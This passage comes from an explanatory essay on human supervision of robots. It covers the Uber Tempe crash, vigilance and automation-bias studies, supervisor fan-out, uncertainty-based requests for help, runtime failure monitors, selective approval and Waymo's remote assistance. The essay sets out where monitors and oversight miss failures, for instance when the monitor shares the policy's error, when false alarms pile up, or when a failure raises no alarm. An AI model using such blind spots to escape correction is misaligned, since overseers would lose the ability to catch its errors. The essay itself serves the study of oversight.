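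The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 s on the same section of road a lap earlier. NTSB investigators found that streetlights lit the woman's path and that nothing blocked the operator's view. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to start responding. The operator could have stopped the car in time by braking fully within 1.9 s of the end of a bend, which the car reached 3.9 s before impact. If she had needed 1.6 s to notice, judge and brake, the same time the kitchen owner needs to press the button, she would have had 0.3 s to spare.

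The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But she put the phone in place at the start of the trip, and we can't tell from one crash whether a less reliable car would have kept her watching. The crash also isn't a clear case of the vigilance decrement, because Mackworth's observers were at least trying to watch.

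The Board also concluded that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Its checks in the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

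Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

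### What a display could have changed

The car already had a tablet that showed its route and movement. More detail on that screen wouldn't have helped an operator who was watching a show on her phone.

A display of the car's intent would also have looked reassuring for most of the approach. Until 1.5 s before impact, the software predicted that the object would stay out of the car's way, so the display would have shown a path running straight ahead. An observant operator might have wondered why the object's label kept changing between "vehicle" and "unknown object", but she would have had to look at the road to find out, and there she could have seen the woman without any display.

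A sound can alert someone who is looking elsewhere. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control 3 s later. In Volvo's simulation, the standard collision warning would have sounded 2.5 s before impact. If the operator had braked fully 1.6 s after the warning, the car would have hit the woman at just under 20 mph instead of 39 mph. If the operator had again taken 3 s, she would have responded after the impact.

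An alert at 1.2 s before impact, when Uber's software first recognised the emergency, would have left even less time. For any announcement to help, the software had to recognise the danger earlier. But operators would soon learn to ignore a system that sounds an alarm for every unknown object near the road.

### How many errors do people catch?

Results were more encouraging in a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which 60 people corrected a robot arm by hand as it sorted shapes. People caught the great majority of the planted errors and missed fewer in the second half of the session than in the first, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. However, the conditions favoured attention. Participants expected a bonus for each success, a session lasted about an hour, and the robot was set to fail in either a quarter or three-quarters of its attempts.

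It is less certain which robot's errors people missed more often. The paper reports that they missed 11.3% of the clumsy robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's, which would contradict the research on rare failures. But those figures conflict with others in the same paper, which show that failures made up 4.1% of the clumsy robot's uncorrected attempts and 7.1% of the competent robot's.

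The clumsy robot was set to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of these, they left about 5.4 failures uncorrected, alongside at most 16 successes. At least a quarter of the uncorrected attempts would then have been failures, not 4.1%. The numbers do fit if the paper has exchanged the two measures:

| | Clumsy robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures out of 64 attempts | 48 | 16 |
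| Share of failures missed, if the measures were exchanged | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Implied share of uncorrected attempts that were failures | 11.1% | 2.5% |
| Figure the paper gives under the other name | 11.3% | 2.8% |

On this reading, people missed more of the competent robot's errors, as research on complacency would predict. The finding that people let a clumsy robot's mistakes pass would be wrong, although they would still have corrected that robot later in its movement. Only the original data could show whether this reading is correct.

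Most people in these experiments intervened late. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing the same task, probably including those in the 2025 study. Many waited until the arm had almost finished. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, so the researchers didn't analyse them separately.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the arm's motion whether and when a person would step in, then removed one feature of the motion at a time. The predictions usually got worse without information about how efficient the path was, or about how directly the arm was heading for the correct hole. Removing the arm's distance from that hole improved the predictions. The researchers infer that people respond to whether the arm is moving as they expect, and pay less attention to how far it still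 has to go. No single feature made a drastic difference, and a feature that helps a network predict people's behaviour isn't necessarily one that people were looking at.

Expertise can make people wait even longer to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. They saw the robot's planned path on a map and the view from its camera, and could send it to a new position once per run. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience.

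Novices stepped in earliest, usually at an obvious sign such as the robot standing still. More experienced people gave it time to recover, and their interventions worked better. After a novice stepped in, the robot explored no more of the tunnels on average than it would have alone. Novices were still about as confident as experts (7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8), though only 19 of the 27 people answered that question.

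In the run most relevant to legible plans, the robot didn't get stuck, but at a junction near the end it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people recognised and corrected the mistake, even though the display included the robot's planned path. Each run ended at the first intervention, so anyone who had stepped in earlier never reached the junction. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that people overlook a bad plan when the robot is moving normally. The group of experts was also tiny, and the statistical tests appear to treat the 108 runs as independent even though each person contributed four.

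People notice errors that are dramatic enough. In the main experiment of *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, 23 people taught a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, and the arm then dropped a box as a planned error. All 23 reported the error afterwards. Two of them had shown no visible reaction, and another two had reacted strongly even to normal movements. Among the other 19, expressions first changed an average of 0.5 s after the error became clear.

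The reaction was quick, but the box had already left the gripper. The recordings total only about a minute per participant, so the experiment doesn't test sustained attention. Software that tried to detect the error from people's faces took about 3.25 s and raised an average of 0.61 false alarms per trial.

### The case for trained supervisors

These results partly support the reply that trained, engaged supervisors do catch errors. The operator who stopped a robot arm in Benford and colleagues' dance workshops caught an error, but had only that arm to watch, for a limited time, with people nearby who could be hurt.

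Uber's record before the crash could also count in the operators' favour. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across all of Uber's test sites, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. But the report doesn't include a count of how often operators prevented a crash by intervening, so we can't use it to calculate what share of the system's errors they caught.

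Training helps people recognise trouble and know what to do about it. The woman in the driver's seat had completed a course of at least three weeks, which used dummies as pedestrians, and had won an award for her performance. But her training couldn't help while she was looking at her phone. Supervisors also have to stay engaged through months in which nothing goes wrong, and none of the robot experiments lasted long enough to test whether people can do this.

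### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation can help people notice a mistake or persuade them to accept it. In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment with delivery routes, explanations that compared the robot's plan with specific alternatives helped people reject bad routes. Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

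The effort of checking may explain much of the difference. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, highlighting the suggested route reduced overreliance, because following a marked route takes far less work than solving the maze. People have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as solving the original problem.

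By that reasoning, a path drawn to the wine glass is a useful explanation because the kitchen owner can see at once where it ends. Checking a paragraph about why the robot chose the glass takes longer than looking at the table. None of these three experiments involved a moving robot, and participants could take their time. The owner would have even less reason to read the paragraph while the robot's arm was moving.

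### Attention checks, shorter shifts and approvals

After the crash in Tempe, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited testing to 25 mph and installed a camera that monitors the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounds and a supervisor receives a report. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 s, so the system would probably have raised several alarms before the final glance. Those alarms might have changed the outcome. The NTSB judged that the changes began to address the problem, but it had no measurements of how many more errors the operators would catch. The camera also tracks only where drivers look, and they can look at the road without paying attention to it.

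If two people each missed a quarter of errors and their lapses were independent, only about 6% of errors would get past both. In practice, both may get bored on the same dull stretch of road, and each may rely on the other to watch.

Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours to 4 hours per shift, with a mandatory break after 2 hours. Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but the Board found no evidence that the Tempe operator was tired. She was only about two and a half hours into her shift and had been driving for about 45 minutes. The performance of Mackworth's observers also declined within the first hour. To prevent that, supervisors would have to change places every half-hour or so, which is expensive when the cost is spread over few robots.

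Planting fake errors addresses the rarity of real ones more directly. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag. A robot's display could occasionally show a wrong path while the robot stood still, and record whether the supervisor rejected it. With one fake an hour, supervisors would see errors regularly instead of once every 12.5 weeks, and their responses would provide a measure of how often they were paying attention. The fakes would have to resemble real errors, or people would learn to spot only the fakes. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for a different purpose. A competent robot might deliberately make occasional harmless mistakes so that people expect less of it and make fewer needless corrections.

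Requiring approval solves the timing problem because the robot waits, but errors remain just as rare. If a robot asks for approval every five minutes, a person approves about 6,000 plans in 500 hours, and only one of them is dangerous. Pressing "yes" can easily become a habit. If the robot asks only before actions that are hard to undo, and these are 1% of the total, the person sees 60 requests in the same period and has more reason to read each one.

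How a person gives approval also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that interrupt quick agreement, for instance by making people decide for themselves before they see an AI system's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less. The kitchen owner could tap the object they want moved before the robot reveals its choice, and software could compare the two. If the owner tapped the cup and the robot had chosen the glass, the arm would stay still, even if the owner would have approved the glass without looking.

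### Warning people about automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is weaker, requiring only that the people overseeing a high-risk system can remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that design and working conditions also cause the bias, that the Act puts most of the duty on the companies that provide AI systems, and that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce. They propose that technical standards draw on research into automation bias and that the organisations using the systems share the responsibility.

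Uber's operators still used their phones even though the company covered its phone ban in the first week of training and could dismiss people for breaking it. Following a warning about automation bias is harder, because people can tell when they are holding a phone but may not notice that they have stopped checking a machine's decisions. The employer also decides how long a shift lasts, how many people share the work and whether anyone reviews the video, so an operator who understands the bias still can't change those conditions.

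## Can a robot be supervised without constant watching?

Shorter shifts and attention checks may help a supervisor notice more errors, but they don't reduce the number of supervisors needed. If every robot needs its own watcher, a company with 100 robots needs 100 people on each shift. The kitchen owner gains little from an arm that clears the table only while they stand beside it with a stop button. Supervision also slows the development of better robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that every physical trial takes human oversight, robot time and resets, and wears the hardware.

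### How many robots can one person handle?

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at once. Researchers in human-robot interaction have long estimated it as

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time a robot can be left alone}}{\text{time per intervention}} + 1$$

If a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the person can help 10 other robots before the first one needs attention again, so one person can supervise an estimated 11 robots.

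This works only if the robots take turns perfectly, because 11 robots take up all of the person's time. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some robots have to wait. The table shows what a standard queueing model predicts when both times vary randomly around averages of 10 minutes and 1 minute.

| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
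| 3 | 27% | 12 s |
| 6 | 52% | 38 s |
| 11 | 84% | 2 min 9 s |

A 2-minute wait only wastes time when a robot is stuck against a wall, but even the 12 s wait is far too long when an arm is 1.6 s away from a wine glass. One person can therefore supervise several robots only if each can stop safely and wait.

The person also has to work out what a robot was doing before they can help it. If this takes another minute, each intervention lasts 2 minutes and the estimate falls from 11 robots to 6. A legible plan could save some of that time by showing the task, the finished steps and the reason the robot stopped.

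The formula doesn't account for how the person finds out that a robot needs help. If they have to keep checking all 11 robots, they are watching constantly again. To avoid this, either the robot has to signal that it needs help or a runtime monitor has to raise an alarm.

### Deciding when to ask

A robot that asks about everything is no better than one that needs a watcher, so it has to measure its own uncertainty. KnowNo, which researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. It works with a language model that plans a robot's next step:

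1. The language model lists several possible actions, including "none of these", and gives each a probability.
2. Beforehand, developers collect *n* example situations in which they know the right action. They score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores. The threshold *q* is the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest.
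4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. If one action remains, it goes ahead. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps any action with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose the kitchen owner asks the arm to put away "the cup", and the model gives 0.62 to the plastic cup, 0.30 to the wine glass and 0.05 to a mug. The robot keeps both the cup and the glass, so it asks which one the owner means. If the model had given the plastic cup 0.92, the robot would have put it away without asking.

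The guarantee is that the set contains the right action with probability at least 1 − ε:

$$P(\text{right action} \in \text{set}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model gets a looser threshold and the robot asks more often. But it requires new situations to statistically resemble the calibration examples, so a threshold calibrated in one kitchen may not be valid in another. The guarantee is also an average over many situations, so the errors could all fall on the hardest ones. For a task with several steps, the calibration has to cover the whole sequence, because ten independent steps that are each right 90% of the time would all be right only about 35% of the time.

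The guarantee covers the choice of action, not its result. The person still has to answer correctly, the robot has to carry out the action successfully, and the text that the language model receives has to describe the scene correctly. If the vision software has labelled the wine glass "plastic cup", the model may be confident about the wrong object, and the robot won't ask.

Later work has moved the decision to ask a person into the robot policy. *CollabVLA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a VLA that outputs an action chunk, a short written reflection and a yes-or-no signal for whether to ask. If the signal is yes, the robot shows the reflection to the person, adds the answer to its instructions and runs the model again. To teach the model when to ask, the researchers made training examples harder by shuffling camera frames, adding similar-looking objects, or altering the actions and goals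 to imitate failures.

Sun and colleagues report higher success rates than existing methods and about half the completion time of agents that generate their own predictions of the future. But the signal comes from an ordinary classifier, so it has no guarantee like KnowNo's. In the simulated tests, a language model played the person. It had a hidden script of the task, so it always knew the goal, unlike a supervisor who has just turned away from another robot.

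A robot's request for help also has to be worth distracting the person. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 students supervise a simulated robot that took items from grocery shelves while they also kept a cursor inside a moving ball. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the student interrupted it, and lost 4 if it failed. On the difficult items, the robot succeeded 75% of the time, so letting it act without interruption was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. That is more than the 1 point for asking, but if the chance that the student interrupts is above 20%, asking is worth more.

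Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a model to the students' behaviour. For a difficult item, it estimates a 13% chance of interruption when the person rates their trust at 7 out of 10 and scores 80% on the ball task, and a 38% chance when trust is 4 and the score is 60%. If only the points matter, the robot should go ahead in the first case and ask in the second. In a follow-up experiment, a policy that took trust and the ball task into account did better than a simpler one for most participants.

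Students' trust averaged 7.0 after the robot asked for help and 6.2 after they interrupted it, although people who already distrusted the robot may have interrupted more. A robot that asks for help has already stopped, so the person can finish what they are doing before responding. But the benefit to the ball task was small. In the fitted model, asking raised the score by about 2 percentage points in three of the four combinations of ball speed and previous outcome, and lowered it by about as much in the fourth.

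### Software that watches the robot

A robot can ask only about uncertainty that it detects. Runtime monitors look for signs of failure whether or not the policy is uncertain.

The system in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores each action chunk before the robot carries it out. Its detector learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts to estimate, from the current camera images, how likely an attempt is to fail. Nobody has to mark the moment of failure, because the training target rises from 0 at the start of a failed attempt to 1 at its end. A second part of the system takes the proposed chunk and predicts how the detector's internal summary of the scene will look afterwards. The detector then scores the predicted summary as it would a current one. An alarm sounds if either the present or the predicted risk passes a threshold, which the developers set using successful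 attempts.

In the kitchen, the current image might look harmless while the robot's hand is still 30 cm from the glass, but the predicted scene could show a problem. The prediction depends on the proposed action. When the researchers replaced the proposed chunk of actions with one from another attempt at the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) fell from 76% to 67%.

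Across four simulated settings, ReAP averaged 80% balanced accuracy and had the best combined score for accuracy and early warning in all four. The published averages imply that it caught about 78% of failures and raised false alarms on about 18% of successes. On a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, balanced accuracy was also 80%. Scoring a chunk added about 14 ms to the policy's computation, so the delay is no obstacle. However, the real-robot system recorded its alarms without acting on them, so the test doesn't show how many failures it could have prevented.

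Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use a simpler signal, the robot's progress through its task. They found that a linear formula can read this from the internal activity of the VLA π0.5. During a task, the monitor compares the reading with the time that has passed:

$$\text{lag} = \text{estimated share of task left} - \left(1 - \frac{\text{time elapsed}}{\text{usual duration}}\right)$$

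If a task usually takes 20 s, a quarter of it should be left after 15 s. If the reading shows 60% left instead, the lag is 0.35, and an alarm sounds if that is above the threshold. The formula is trained only on successful demonstrations, which are much easier to collect than examples of every possible failure.

| Share of the attempt that has passed | Failures caught in simulation, at 5% false alarms |
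|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 100% | 64% |

This kind of monitor detects a problem only after the robot has fallen behind schedule. It may also miss a mistake that doesn't delay the robot, such as putting away the wrong glass.

Results on real robots varied widely by task. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often the monitor gave a failed moment a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 87% for stacking blocks but only 26% for pouring coffee beans without spilling, where a failure may occupy a tiny part of the image. The paper reports an average of 78% over six tasks, but its figures for those tasks average 72%. The individual figures are imprecise because each task had only 20 attempts. When the researchers trained the formula on other tasks, the coffee-bean figure rose to 84%.

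### Is there still time when the alarm sounds?

A monitor can predict a failure correctly but too late for anything to save the task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this in simulation, where they could save the exact state of the robot and its surroundings after every action chunk. For each failed attempt, they went back to these saved states and either let the policy continue or first ran a fixed recovery routine, in which the robot freezes, puts down whatever it is holding, and backs away. They counted a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least 50%.

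One policy had 66 failures. Only 14 of them contained a state from which the policy could have recovered by continuing. With the recovery routine also available, that number rose to 34, leaving 32 with no recoverable state. Among those 34 failures, the last chance to recover came at a median of step 64 of 220. One of the monitors tested, which raised an alarm when the hand had stopped making progress, sounded on average at step 133.

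The value of an alarm depends on the response available. The same routine made things worse for a robot that the researchers had weakened by adding noise to its movements, reducing recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41. A person might rescue cases that neither option could, but the study didn't include one.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also asked whether stopping attempts early is worthwhile. They added up resets and running time, counting each reset of the scene as 1 unit and the running time of a typical successful attempt as 0.1. A correct alarm saves the remaining running time of a doomed attempt, while a false alarm wastes a reset and another attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would stop being worthwhile if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The monitor based on stalled progress had a break-even false-alarm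 rate of 1.0% but an actual rate of 7.3%, so using it gave a higher total than letting failed attempts run out of time. A timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 had a lower total than the monitor, and almost the same total as never intervening.

These results depend on failures doing little harm. Every failed attempt in the study ran out of time, and nothing broke. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to two resets, and the alarm always came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate under the same formula would be about 19%, and the monitor would be worth using. A fairly high rate of false alarms may therefore be acceptable when a robot is handling a wine glass, provided the alarm comes before contact.

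### When most alarms are false

Robots good enough to leave alone rarely fail, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a robot fails 20 of 1,000 tasks, a monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successes will flag 18 failures and 49 of the 980 successes. The person receives 67 alarms, and only about one in four is real.

| Monitor's rates | Real alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are real |
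|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 5% false (the example) | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| 64% caught, 5% false (Progress Probes) | 13 | 49 | 7 | 21% |
| 78% caught, 18% false (ReAP) | 16 | 176 | 4 | 8% |

The last two rows assume that the rates from simulation would hold for a robot that fails only 2% of the time. ReAP's rate is an average over several alarm settings, and a stricter setting would give fewer false alarms but catch fewer failures. If the robot in the example failed 200 times instead of 20, 82% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A monitor that seems excellent on a robot that fails often can therefore become a nuisance as the robot improves, because a larger share of its alarms will be false.

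Even so, the monitor saves a lot of time. If each task lasts 2 minutes, watching all 1,000 takes 33 hours, while checking 67 alarms at a minute each takes just over an hour. But the person may learn that most alarms are false and start dismissing them without looking.

Developers can't fully control the false alarm rate either. One type of monitor in the *RESCUE* experiments had a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, but it averaged 26.5% on new tasks.

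A false alarm does less harm if the first response is mild. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues sent alarms to the recovery routine instead of resetting the scene, the extra overhead fell by a factor of 3 to 13. The robot can try such a routine on its own and call a person only if it fails. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) connected a camera-based monitor to automatic recovery. The complete system finished 39 of 40 simulated sorting tasks and 35 of 40 real packing tasks, with no false recovery triggers observed. That is encouraging, but 40 real attempts without a false trigger are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

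### Approval only for steps that matter

Monitors react to signs of trouble, but a step the robot can't undo is worth checking even when everything looks normal. The robot could work alone on reversible steps, such as moving a sponge, and wait for approval before cutting, pouring or picking up glass.

Under a simple rule, a robot asks its owner before acting when the chance of harm multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of asking. If a robot arm drops 1% of what it lifts, the expected loss is 20 cents for a €20 glass and 1 cent for a €1 plastic cup. If interrupting the owner costs the equivalent of 10 cents, the arm should ask about the glass but not the cup.

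An arm that mistakes a glass for a plastic cup will calculate a loss of 1 cent and go ahead without asking, so some of the triggers for approval should not depend on whether the policy recognizes objects correctly. A designer could require approval for any grasp in a marked area of the table, or for any movement above a certain force.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts such rules in separate software between the robot's planner and its motors. The rules can vary by setting, so an action that runs freely in simulation may require approval in a room with people. The same software watches the action while it runs, and can undo steps or hand control to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, it blocked 96% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, it reduced the share of unsafe actions that continued from 100% to 22%.

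Systems that only checked actions beforehand blocked unauthorised actions equally well, but detected none of the problems that arose later. Selective approval therefore still needs a monitor, though about one in five unsafe actions in these trials continued even with monitoring.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, supervises its cars largely by having them ask for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, compared with one operator per car in Uber's tests in Tempe. Staff time comes to about 1.8 minutes per ride, and the agents probably spend less than that helping, since they also wait between requests.

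The ratio isn't a measured fan-out, because some of the vehicles are parked or charging at any moment. Calculating how long a car can be left alone would require knowing how often agents step in. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often their agents do, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

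Waymo's remote agents don't drive the cars. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* quotes Waymo as saying that the car starts each request for help and can use or reject the advice it gets. For example, an agent might tell a car whether to leave a blocked lane. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

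*Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* (Particle News) summarises Waymo's letter to the senator. It gives the typical one-way network delay as 150 ms from support centres in the United States and 250 ms from those abroad. Waymo also said the car resolves most requests itself before a person responds.

These delays don't include the time an agent needs to understand the scene and answer. Even if the agent answers instantly, a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m while a picture goes to an overseas centre and the reply comes back. Remote assistance therefore can't replace a stop button. The car has to avoid collisions by itself, and the agent helps once the car can safely wait for a reply.

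Requests may also come all at once. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights across a city and 500 cars asked for help in the same minute, 70 agents taking a minute each would reach the last cars after about 7 minutes. The February staffing figures may also no longer apply, because Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared for.

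Remote assistants can also give bad advice. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions from a remote assistant. Senator Markey's office (2026) says that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the safety of the car and the remote assistant has to be judged together. This is a better test than whether the assistant counts as a driver, because miscommunication can occur even between a good car and a good assistant.

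### Failures that raise no alarm

According to the Particle News summary, Waymo's agents don't passively watch live video. If a car makes a mistake without recognising that it needs help, an agent is unlikely to see it in time. Monitors in general have the same problem, because they move a person's attention from the robots to the alarms, so nobody sees a failure that sets off no alarm.

Checking alarms should suffer less from the vigilance decrement than watching every task, because failures appear more often. In the example with 1,000 tasks, someone watching every task sees a failure in one task out of 50, while someone checking alarms finds a failure in about one alarm out of four. A monitor that misses 2 failures in 20 would also do better than Mackworth's observers, who came to miss about a quarter of signals. A monitor with the Progress Probes' rates would do worse than those observers.

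The monitor and the policy may make the same mistake, which is the harder problem. A monitor that estimates progress from the policy's internal activity will probably not detect the error if the policy has mistaken the wine glass for the cup. A check that compares the robot's reasoning with its action will pass if both involve the same wrong object. A monitor with its own camera and separately trained software is less likely to repeat the error, but it can still miss something small, such as a few spilled coffee beans.

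Somebody therefore has to check the monitor too, and failures without alarms are hard to find by sampling. In the example, 933 tasks raise no alarm and 2 of them are failures. A supervisor who reviews a random 50 out of every 933 such tasks will find a missed failure, on average, about once in every 9,000 tasks. Inspecting the results of tasks is usually quicker. A camera can compare the table before and after each task, and a broken glass is easy to see. This shows the owner how often the monitor misses a failure, but only after the damage is done.
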